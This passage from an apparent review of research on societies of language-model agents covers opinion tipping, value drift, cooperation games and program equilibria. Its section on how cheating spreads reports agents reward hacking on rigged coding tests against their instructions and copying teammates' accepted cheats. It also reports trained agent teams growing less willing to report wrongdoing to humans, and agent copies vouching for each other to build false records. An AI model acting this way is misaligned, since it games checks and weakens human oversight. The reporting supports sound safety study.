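If *β* is above 1 and the leaning towards A is weak, this equation has three solutions: a state in which nearly everyone holds A, a state in which nearly everyone holds B, and the tipping point between them. As *h* grows, the B state and the tipping point move towards each other until they meet and disappear. At that moment the curve tanh *β*(*m* + *h*) just touches the straight line *m*, so the two have the same slope. The line's slope is 1. The curve's slope is *β*(1 − tanh² *β*(*m* + *h*)), which is *β*(1 − *m*²) because the tanh term equals *m*. Setting *β*(1 − *m*²) equal to 1 gives *m* = −√(1 − 1/*β*), with a minus sign because B has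 the majority. Rearranging the equation for *m* gives *h* = (1/*β*) artanh *m* − *m*, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Putting in the value of *m* gives the critical leaning:

*h*_c = √(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) artanh √(1 − 1/*β*)

For *β* = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so *h*_c is 0.707 − 0.881/2, or about 0.27. A group with a leaning of 0.1 can therefore get stuck on the opinion its members lean against, but a group with a leaning of 0.3 cannot.

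To check the boundary, De Marzo and colleagues tested 20 opinion pairs for each model, starting groups with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. The formula separated the groups that stayed on that side from those that recovered. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 60% of the pairs fell in the region where a group can get stuck, compared with about 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

The group can also keep its new opinion after the pressure that caused the change has ended. In one test, agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B favoured "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started from an even split. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents that always supported "biological sex classification", and the 50 ordinary agents switched to it and kept it after the stubborn agents left. None of them remembered the stubborn agents, but each still saw a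 list in which nearly everyone else held that opinion, which was enough to make it answer the same way. In the worked example with *h* = 0.1, about two agents in 50 would still hold A, and chance alone would have to raise that number to more than 20 before the group could recover, which is possible but would take a very long time. By contrast, a group that strongly favoured renewable energy switched under pressure from 225 stubborn agents but returned to its old opinion once they had gone.

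In this work, "misaligned" means only that a group has settled on the opposite of what the same models would choose together from an even start. For example, a group stuck on dogs is misaligned if its model leans towards cats. If a model leaned towards a harmful opinion, a group pushed to the better view would also count as misaligned. De Marzo and colleagues warn that a tipped group would systematically deviate from human values, but this follows only if the model's leaning matched those values.

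The set-up also makes conformity more likely, because each agent sees only a list of other agents' opinions and has no facts, arguments or instructions to weigh against them. The models were fairly small or had little or no chance to reason before answering. More capable models may not be less prone to conformity, though, because De Marzo and colleagues report that they tend to follow the majority more closely.

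### How cheating spreads

Copying a letter or an opinion breaks no rule. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents would also copy reward hacking, which their instructions forbade. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task properly. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

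Each agent received a programming problem in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Agents were not allowed to tailor code to particular test inputs, and had to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault, or it could cheat by making its code produce the wrong answer.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of the code teammates had submitted. The record marked code as accepted if it passed the tests and as rejected if it didn't. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

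A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, so they were not imitating earlier cheats. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When agents working alone read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents who had an empty record and did not see the sentence, only 4 of 68 cheated. Cheating was still banned, but agents could learn from the sentence what the system would reward.

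Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, much as people break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval. The cheat may also show them a method that works on a problem they cannot solve honestly. The effect of the labels supports the first explanation, and the fact that agents also copied rejected cheats supports the second. In a further comparison, all 84 agents copied a cheat that the record presented as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 copied the identical cheat when the record presented it as their own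 earlier attempt. This suggests that most of the effect in that test did not depend on any sense of belonging to a group.

Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. When the record showed a cheat with no label, 54 of 84 agents copied it, and a warning from an honest teammate in the team chat reduced this to 18. In a direct comparison, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% cheated after the same warning about an accepted one. Repeating the warning also helped with unlabelled cheats. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

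To test how far one agent's cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents gave warnings, the share rose only to 12%. Over the whole experiment, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Because Vaid planted the first cheat, the experiment shows that exposure started the spread. The gap between 44% and 2% is less certain evidence about cause, because Vaid did not randomly assign which agents later had cheating neighbours.

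Agents carried the habit over to new tasks mainly when the old text was still in view. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. There, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. These results are consistent with a norm that depends on the conversation and has little effect on an agent that starts without it. They would be less reassuring if developers later trained a model on the conversations.

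One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied a teammate's cheat. It saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation, because the model recognised what was wrong with the test. But resistance does not seem to be a fixed trait of one company's models. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that Claude Opus 4.7 often copied cheats from teammates' code, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost never did. In their experiments, cheating on hard problems could also continue down a chain of agents after the original cheater had left. Most of these groups ran on a single model, and a later section describes how models changed their conduct in a mixed society.

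Ideas can also spread through ordinary conversation, without any code to copy. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a team a cause to promote, such as whale welfare or AI dominance over humans. Some teams dropped their work and took up the cause. Harmful causes spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning in an agent's initial instructions made that agent almost immune. This warning worked better than most of Vaid's, possibly because the agents read it before encountering the idea and because nothing in their task rewarded them for adopting it.

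### How far values shift, and for how long

Cheats and slogans are specific things that agents can copy. Several studies from 2026 examine whether the broader values agents express also change, such as how much they care about friendship, wealth or tradition.

*ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) tests 56 values from a standard psychological survey. An agent reads the answers of five other agents, some of which the researchers have pushed to an extreme, and then answers the same questions. Another model scores how strongly each answer endorses the value, from 0 to 10. The paper measures influence as a slope, the number of points an agent's score moves when the others' average score moves by one point.

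Averaged over all the values, the slope ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B, with GPT-4o at 0.41. So if the other agents' average moved by three points, a Llama agent would move by about one point and a Gemma agent by nearly two. Some values shifted more easily than others. In the most detailed test, on the small model Qwen3-8B, concern for public image moved a lot and true friendship moved little. Values about others' welfare were the most resistant broad group, with an average slope of 0.45, compared with 0.56 for all values.

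The slope also affects how long a shift lasts. If agents work in sequence and each stage reads only the stage before it, each step multiplies the shift by roughly the slope. After three steps, a slope of 0.28 would leave about 2% of the original shift, a slope of 0.59 about 21%, and a slope of 0.98 about 94%. Liu and colleagues saw this pattern when they pushed only the first layer of a layered group. Values with a low slope returned towards normal within the first few rounds, while those with a high slope stayed displaced.

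A shared piece of work can preserve a shift much better. Liu and colleagues also set up a writing team in which one agent planned a text, a second drafted it and a third revised it. They gave only the planner an instruction favouring a particular value. For both values they tried, the instruction's influence reached the final text almost undiminished. The other two agents were carrying out a plan, so they may have passed the value on without shifting towards it themselves.

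Agents can also revert while the pressure continues. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, simulated an election campaign among 104 agents, five of which held fixed extreme views. After each round they asked all the agents questions such as how willing they were to share unverified claims of vote-rigging. The table shows the average shift towards the extremists' position on a seven-point scale. The extremists' own fixed answers account for about 0.2 points of each figure.

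| Model | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.85 | 2.78 | not run |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.84 | 2.89 | not run |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.89 | 2.86 | not run |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.53 | 1.15 | 0.90 |

Claude agents at first shifted almost as far as the others, then moved most of the way back even though the extremists were still there. The experiment does not show why. It also provides little evidence of how long the other models' shifts would have lasted, because Chen and colleagues ended each run once the answers had nearly stopped changing, which took two rounds for those models.

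It is also unclear how much of the shift the extremists caused. Chen and colleagues compared the agents' answers with a survey taken before any interaction, so the figures include whatever effect the campaign and the conversations would have had without extremists. In a similar simulation of a financial crisis, the shift was 2.80 points with one extremist and 2.83 with ten. A single extremist may be enough to cause the shift, but the crisis itself could also have alarmed the agents and led to the same figures. Having a group discuss the crisis without extremists would help distinguish between these explanations.

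Over longer periods, individual agents can look very stable. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) gave about 1,200 agents the backgrounds and values of real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. The agents held about 3,900 conversations on subjects such as unemployment benefits and the retirement age, and kept summaries of what they had discussed. Only 2% to 7% of them drifted, depending on the model. This may be an underestimate, because the paper compared each agent's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two.

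The rate of drift was low, but on the stricter of two measures, more than half of the agents failed to express their assigned values even in their first two conversations. The population also became less moderate. People with moderate positions on both of the survey's main scales made up 19.8% of the original profiles, but only 13.0% of the final ones for GPT-4o, 7.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.6% for Gemma 4 E4B. When Atif and colleagues removed the demographic details and gave agents only their values, GPT-4o expressed the assigned values in 71% of cases instead of 44%. This suggests that agents often followed the model's own associations with a person's age, country or religion and never took on the assigned values.

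## How repeated dealings, reputation and punishment support cooperation

Agents can spread a cooperative norm by imitating each other, but any one of them may still gain by breaking it. That gain can disappear if the agent expects to meet the same partner again, if other partners will hear what it did, or if it faces a threat of punishment.

### When meeting again makes cooperation pay

Suppose the two agents that exchange data each get 3 points when both cooperate and 1 when both defect. When only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. After every round they have a chance *δ* of meeting again, and neither knows which round will be the last. If they did know, neither would have a selfish reason to cooperate in the last round, and therefore neither would in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

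Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. An agent that always cooperates expects 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − *δ*). An agent that defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperation pays at least as well if

3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

Multiplying by 1 − *δ* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*δ*, so the chance of meeting again must be at least 1/2.

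Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. An agent can exploit it by alternating between defecting and cooperating, which earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1 − *δ*²). Steady cooperation does at least as well if 3(1 + *δ*) ≥ 5, so the chance of meeting again, *δ*, must be at least 2/3.

| Chance of meeting again | Cooperate throughout | Defect against permanent retaliation | Alternate against tit-for-tat |
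|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.8 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 13.9 |

Meeting these thresholds makes lasting cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee that it will start. Two agents that each expect the other to defect forever have no reason to cooperate, however likely they are to meet again.

Current language models respond to repetition. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models in four social dilemmas. All of them always defected in single games. Repeating the games produced cooperation, but much less when the co-players varied.

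### Mistakes and forgiveness

Under permanent retaliation, a single mistaken move ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat does somewhat better. If agent A defects by accident, B defects in the next round while A cooperates, then A defects while B cooperates, and they keep alternating. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second mistake can leave both defecting, for 1 point each a round.

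An agent can end the feud by sometimes cooperating after a defection. If each agent forgives with probability *g*, the feud stops the first time one of them declines to retaliate. With *g* at one quarter, that happens after three retaliations on average.

Forgiveness also makes cheating cheaper. A single defection gains 2 points (5 instead of 3). In the next round, if there is one, the cheater loses 3 points unless its partner forgives. Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as 3*δ*(1 − *g*) is at least 2, or

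*g* ≤ 1 − 2/(3*δ*)

An agent can safely forgive a larger share of defections when it is more likely to meet its partner again, up to a limit of one third. It can forgive up to 26% when the chance of meeting again is 90%, but none when the chance is two-thirds.

### Reputation among strangers

Many agents will deal with each other only once. Indirect reciprocity can still support cooperation among them if they help those known to have helped others. The standard model is the donor game, in which a donor can pay a cost *c* to give a recipient a benefit *b*. Suppose donors refuse anyone they know to have refused others, and *q* is the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record. An agent that refuses to give saves *c* now and loses *b* with probability *q* when its own turn to receive comes. Giving pays if *qb* > *c*, or

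*q* > *c*/*b*

If a gift doubles on receipt, giving up 10 units delivers 20, so *q* must be above 50%. At 40%, an agent that refuses to give saves 10 units but loses an expected 8 later, so it does better by keeping its money. At 60%, it loses an expected 12, so it does better by giving. If the gift tripled, the threshold would fall to one third. These figures assume that the agent is sure to have a turn as recipient. If that chance is only 80%, the threshold for a doubling gift rises to 62.5%.

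If a record only counts gifts and refusals, an agent that refuses a known cheat damages its own record. Any agents that give to everyone do no worse than careful givers as long as nobody cheats, so their numbers can grow by chance until cheats have plenty of easy targets. The usual solution is justified punishment, which lets an agent refuse someone with a bad record and keep its own record good. For records that are either good or bad, theorists have identified eight kinds of norm that keep cooperation stable, and all of them include this rule.

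Justified punishment requires agents to know who refused to cooperate with whom, and why. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) notes that norms of justified punishment can become unstable when agents' private, noisy observations differ. For example, B might refuse to cooperate with C after seeing C cheat. If D saw the refusal but not the cheating, D will think badly of B and refuse to cooperate with B, and anyone who knows B's reason will then think badly of D.

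Gossip can fill such gaps. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), self-interested language-model agents play a donor game in which no pair meets twice and share public messages about one another. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient*, work of this kind shows that gossip can sustain cooperation when agents read others' messages before they act.

### The donor game over ten generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) was the first major test of whether groups of language models would develop indirect reciprocity. Twelve agents, all running on the same model, played 12 rounds of a donor game in which the recipient got twice what the donor gave. Each agent began with 10 units, alternated between giving and receiving, and never met the same partner twice. A donor saw the share of resources the recipient had last given away, what that recipient's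 partner had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.

Before playing, each agent wrote its strategy in one sentence. After the game, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores as advice and wrote their own modified versions. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations and ran the whole process five times for each of three models.

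Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average, GPT-4o groups became less generous, and Gemini 1.5 Flash groups often improved for a while and then collapsed. One first-generation Claude agent planned to open with a gift of 40%, while one from the tenth generation planned to open with 62% and to cut its gifts to stingy recipients. In the GPT-4o examples, the opening gift fell from 20% to 6%.

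Even Claude groups succeeded in only three of the five runs. The first generation gave away between 50% and 54% on average in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that groups end up defecting if their initial generosity is below some threshold. That would fit the theory, in which both cooperation and defection can sustain themselves, but five runs are too few to establish that such a threshold exists.

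When donors saw only the recipient's last gift, cooperation increased less among Claude agents and disappeared among Gemini agents. This suggests that the longer record helped, either because agents used it to judge whether a refusal was justified or because they learned more from it about the group as a whole.

Vallinder and Hughes also tried a version in which a donor could spend some of its resources to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's. Claude groups ended up richer on average, although their agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14% and became much poorer, while GPT-4o groups changed little. Such rare punishment by Claude agents is consistent with an effective threat, but results varied so much between Claude runs that chance may explain part of the gain.

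Selection may not have caused the rise in generosity. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so the model may have made strategies more generous each time it rewrote them. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) raises this problem and adds a neutral condition to its own experiment to check for it.

All three models date from 2024, so their ranking is weak evidence about current ones. Tewolde and colleagues found that mechanisms such as reputation can produce cooperation among models that defect in single games, and that the mechanisms worked better when the simulation favoured whichever models earned most. Binding contracts and trusted mediators worked best. According to *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), however, a 2026 follow-up involving both Vallinder and Hughes found that prompts collapsed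 into defection when selection acted on individuals but stayed cooperative when it acted on groups.

### Who pays for punishment

In a public goods game, punishment can single out a free rider, which withholding contributions cannot do, but somebody has to pay for it.

Suppose four agents have 20 points each, and every point in the common pot returns 0.4 points to each of them. An agent that withholds all 20 points gains 12, because it keeps 20 but loses the 8 they would have returned to it. If spending 1 point on punishment removes 3 from the target, the others can cancel that gain by spending 4 points in total. If the free rider then contributes again, each of the other three receives 8 more points per round. All three benefit from the punishment, but each would prefer that another agent spend the points on it.

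Recovering the cost of punishment is harder in larger groups. If the same total return is spread over 64 agents, cancelling the free rider's gain costs 6.5 points, and once the free rider contributes again, each of the others gains only 0.5 points per round. An agent that paid for the punishment alone would need 13 rounds to recover those points.

One answer is a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. At the same rate, where giving up 1 point takes 3 from the target, the group gives up about 2.2 points to impose a 6.5-point loss on an agent that shirked, and about 0.7 to punish an agent that failed to punish the shirker. Each further level takes a third as many points as the one before, and nobody has to give up points to punish while everyone expects enforcement.

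The same arrangement can hold a harmful norm in place. *In Search of Machine Normativity* cites a 1992 result by Boyd and Richerson that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group. It also describes a 2024 experiment by Horiguchi and others in which language-model agents developed metanorms. But when the prompts made agents very bold and vengeful, cheating became almost universal in two of ten runs, and agents punished those who punished it.

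Experiments with people have found that the option to punish raises contributions. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) gave small open-weight models the same option in a four-agent game with 20 points each. Final contributions fell significantly in four of the nine models that could be compared, by up to 53% of the points agents had to give. The models that spent most on punishment also had the largest falls, but this correlation doesn't show whether punishment discouraged giving or a fall in giving provoked punishment. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

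*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested punishment together with imitation and voting. The agents harvest a shared resource that regrows fastest when it is half full. Nobody tells them how their actions affect their payoffs, so they have to learn from results. In each round, an agent decides how hard to harvest, can give up some of its own payoff to punish another agent, and sees how well some of its peers have done. All the agents then propose a rule for the group in ordinary language and vote.

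Gupta and colleagues first checked the design with simple programmed agents, whose cooperation faded once punishment was switched off. They then varied whether the resource was rich or scarce and whether the language-model agents started out altruistic or selfish. Punishment and social learning could produce cooperation with different models, but some models consistently sustained it better than others. Every agent received the exact text of the winning rule for the next round, so some of the compliance may come from the models' training to follow instructions.

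### Cooperation out of habit

An agent can contribute because it has weighed the situation or because it always contributes. Huynh and colleagues distinguished these two reasons in an October 2026 study of a collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units towards a common target of 120. If the group misses the target, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability *p*.

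If each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average. The group therefore does better by reaching the target when *p* is above 1/2 and by contributing nothing when *p* is below 1/2, and at zero risk a contribution only reduces the contributor's payoff.

When six copies of the same model played with the standard prompt, four of the five models contributed about the same amount at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk. Huynh and colleagues then tried neutral wording, with and without a statement that only the player's own final payoff mattered. The table shows the average contribution per player under neutral wording.

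| | No risk, goal not stated | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a small contribution at low risk to the full share at high risk. Wasted contributions at zero risk are a clearer sign of habit than contributions at 10% risk, which a very cautious player might make. Ignorance of the payoffs does not seem to be the main cause. When the researchers asked separately which choice paid more, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly at each level of risk, but kept contributing the same amount.

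The agents adapted to their partners to some extent. In games with five scripted partners, the partners' behaviour explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in what four of the models contributed, while the level of risk explained almost none. Claude and Gemini largely stopped contributing once their contributions could no longer affect the outcome. Qwen and Grok each wasted more than 10 units on average after partners who never contributed had made the target impossible to reach. The prompt did not show the running total, so agents whose group had already reached the target may have kept contributing partly because of poor arithmetic.

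Habits that work among copies of one model can fail in groups that mix models. Groups of Gemini agents reached the target every time, but each agent contributed exactly an equal share, which left no margin. Qwen agents usually contributed nothing in the last round. When one Qwen agent joined five Gemini agents, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude or Grok agents tended to contribute more than necessary, so they could reach the target despite the same shortfall.

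### Whether reasoning makes models free-ride

Habitual cooperation might disappear as models get better at working out what benefits them. Two studies from 2025 seemed to show this. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* compared GPT-4o with o1, an early OpenAI model that reasons step by step before it answers. Reasoning reduced cooperation and the punishment of defectors, and in mixed groups, o1 agents lowered cooperation and the group's earnings.

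In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, agents chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. Agents running on Llama 3.3 70B, which does not reason before answering, contributed an average of 18.7 of their 20 tokens, close to the 18.3 recorded for people in a similar experiment. Agents running on the reasoning model o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4 and gave 5 tokens or fewer 69% of the time. Every model used rewards more often than punishments, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded.

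The o1-mini agents did not profit from this, earning 39.8 tokens a round compared with 48.1 for GPT-4o agents, because cooperation in their groups broke down. They also could not build reputations, since the researchers shuffled the agents' identities every round. Other reasoning models behaved differently, although two of the reasoning models had only one run each. At its medium setting, o3-mini contributed 11.1 tokens and never free-rode.

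Newer results weaken the claim that reasoning causes models to defect. In tests by Tewolde and colleagues, recent models defected in single games whether or not they reasoned, so the earlier gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models had disappeared. Reasoning can still have a large effect on a particular model. Bin Tareaf found that telling the small model Qwen3-8B to think step by step cut its cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by 99 percentage points. But swapping the order of the two options cut another Qwen model's cooperation by 58 points, so a large change in one model is weak evidence about models in general. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) also reports differences between developers and between generations of models.

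The most recent evidence comes from *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), an October study that included the reasoning models Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2. These models relied at first on a partner's reputation and then mostly on how the partner played. They tended to give the partner's play more weight than models without reasoning did. Unlike the other models, they also cooperated every time in a game where cooperation was always the better choice.

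These results suggest that reasoning makes models follow incentives more closely. This leads them to defect when a game is played only once, and can lead them to cooperate when partners remember and respond. If so, the rules for interactions between agents would matter more as models improve, because agents would be less likely to cooperate out of habit where the rules reward defection.

### Longer memories and cheaper identities

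Advanced AI agents could deal with one another for much longer than people do. If two agents have a 99% chance of meeting again after each round, they can expect 99 more rounds. An agent that defected against a partner that retaliates permanently would then gain 2 points and lose 198. Complete records would also support cooperation. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of agents on a shared reward. Every agent in these teams can read the full record of any teammate's work, so the chance of knowing a partner's record is close to 1.

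An agent's good record within its team may be of little use to people outside it. During training, these agents kept refusing almost all harmful actions, but in two of three test scenarios they became less likely to report wrongdoing to humans. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because the training never rewarded outside reporting, though they did not test this.

Even an agent with a long memory may have no later dealings to protect, because its owner may create it for one purchase and then delete it. Reputation can still work if it attaches to the owner, who will want to trade again.

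Easily obtained new identities are a more serious problem. Suppose donors know a recipient's record 60% of the time, which is enough to sustain gifts that double in value. If a cheat can return under a new name one time in three, donors know its bad record only 40% of the time, and cheating becomes worthwhile again. Agents could protect themselves by distrusting newcomers or by requiring all newcomers, including honest ones, to put up a deposit that they would forfeit by cheating. In the data exchange, losing a deposit of more than 2 points would outweigh the gain from a single defection.

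An agent's record is harder to interpret when the agent can be copied. If a thousand agents share a model and instructions, a partner could quickly learn much about the rest from the conduct of one. But an owner can change one copy's instructions without changing its name, and copies could vouch for each other to build a false record. Unless partners can inspect an agent's code, they would need to verify who runs it and whether it is still the agent that earned the reputation.

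## How agents that can read, copy or merge with one another could keep agreements

An agent can learn from a partner's reputation how that partner behaved in the past. Software agents could get better evidence, because a program's future behaviour depends on code that another program can read. An agent could show its code to a partner before they make a deal, or run a copy of the partner in a trial situation to see how it acts. Agents that run on the same model could also send each other their internal states, the numbers a neural network computes between reading and answering, instead of describing them in words. Two agents could also hand everything they own to a new agent that pursues both of their goals. People have none of these options and rely on promises, contracts and courts.

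### Programs that cooperate only with their own copies

Suppose the two owners in the data exchange each write a program to play one round for them. Each program receives the other's source code before it moves. The payoffs are still 5, 3, 1 and 0.

An owner could submit a program that compares the other's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If both owners submit this program, each gets 3. If one owner switches to any other program, the other owner's program defects, and the owner who switched gets at most 1. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) called this a program equilibrium, a pair of programs where neither owner could do better by replacing only their own.

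Readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium. It can also support unequal deals. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that program equilibria can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. For example, A's program might always cooperate while B's cooperates only half the time, provided each finds the agreed code when it reads the other. A then averages 1.5 and B averages 4. A's owner may accept this because A would otherwise get 1.

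Cooperation breaks down easily between programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), by Andrew Critch, points out that adding a comment to one program is enough to make the other defect, although comments have no effect on what a program does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, compares a world of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. Owners could add a list of approved partners, but they would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

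A more flexible program would run the other program and copy its move. If both programs do this, each waits for the other and neither ever finishes. A later solution has each program cooperate outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise run the other program and copy its move. The chain of programs running each other then ends after 20 runs on average, and two such programs always cooperate. A program that always defects against one of them gets 5 in 5% of games and 1 in the others. Its average is 1.2, which is less than it would get by cooperating.

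### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues designed a program called FairBot that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. The proofs use the axioms of ordinary arithmetic, because logicians can translate statements about programs into statements about numbers. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

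FairBot's behavior against another FairBot is less obvious, because each will cooperate only if it finds a proof that the other will, which looks circular. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, resolves this apparent circularity. It states that if a system of axioms can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", the system can also prove S itself.

Let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate", and suppose S has a proof. Then there is a proof that the second FairBot cooperates, so the first finds it and cooperates. The second cooperates for the same reason, so S is true. This argument uses only the code of the two programs, so "if S has a proof, then S is true" is provable in arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable in arithmetic too. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

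The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then S is true". If L had a proof, the system could check that proof, combine the result with L and so prove S. By assumption, S is true if it has a proof. So if L has a proof, S is true, which is what L states. The system has now proved L, and S follows.

FairBots don't need identical code, and they can even use different systems of axioms. The argument also works for programs that stop searching at a fixed proof length, if the limit is high enough.

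The outcome depends on what the program tries to prove. If a program cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, the same reasoning leads two copies of it to prove that both defect, so both do, even though the program looks more trusting than FairBot. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, solved the open problem of what happens when this program meets a FairBot with the same limit on proof length. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and any proof into another of equal length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. Since no opponent can exploit FairBot, FairBot must defect and the trusting program must cooperate.

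FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could earn more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to defect in this case. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. Proving the second condition requires a slightly stronger set of axioms, because it involves proving that another program's search for a proof will fail. The table shows what each program earns.

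| Program | Against its own copy | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy program | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the others here, but no program is best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that punishes it for some arbitrary feature of its code.

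### How much agents need to know about each other

Real agents will usually know only part of how another agent works. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this with eight simple programs, each of which receives a signal about its opponent's identity. They measured transparency from 0, where the signal gives no information, to 1, where it identifies the opponent exactly. A program's caution is how sure it must be, before cooperating, that its opponent is one it would cooperate with.

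Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With caution at 0.8 and signals based on the programs' behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible, and selection led every simulated population to it. With caution at 0.5, the threshold was 0.14, but programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

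The exact thresholds depend on which eight programs took part and on a convention about how long certain proofs have to be, which is an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite convention, populations still cooperated at high transparency, but there was no single threshold.

### Language models that read each other's strategies

Reading arbitrary code was too hard for programs until language models arrived. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) recounts a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, but the top three finishers ignored it and played randomly.

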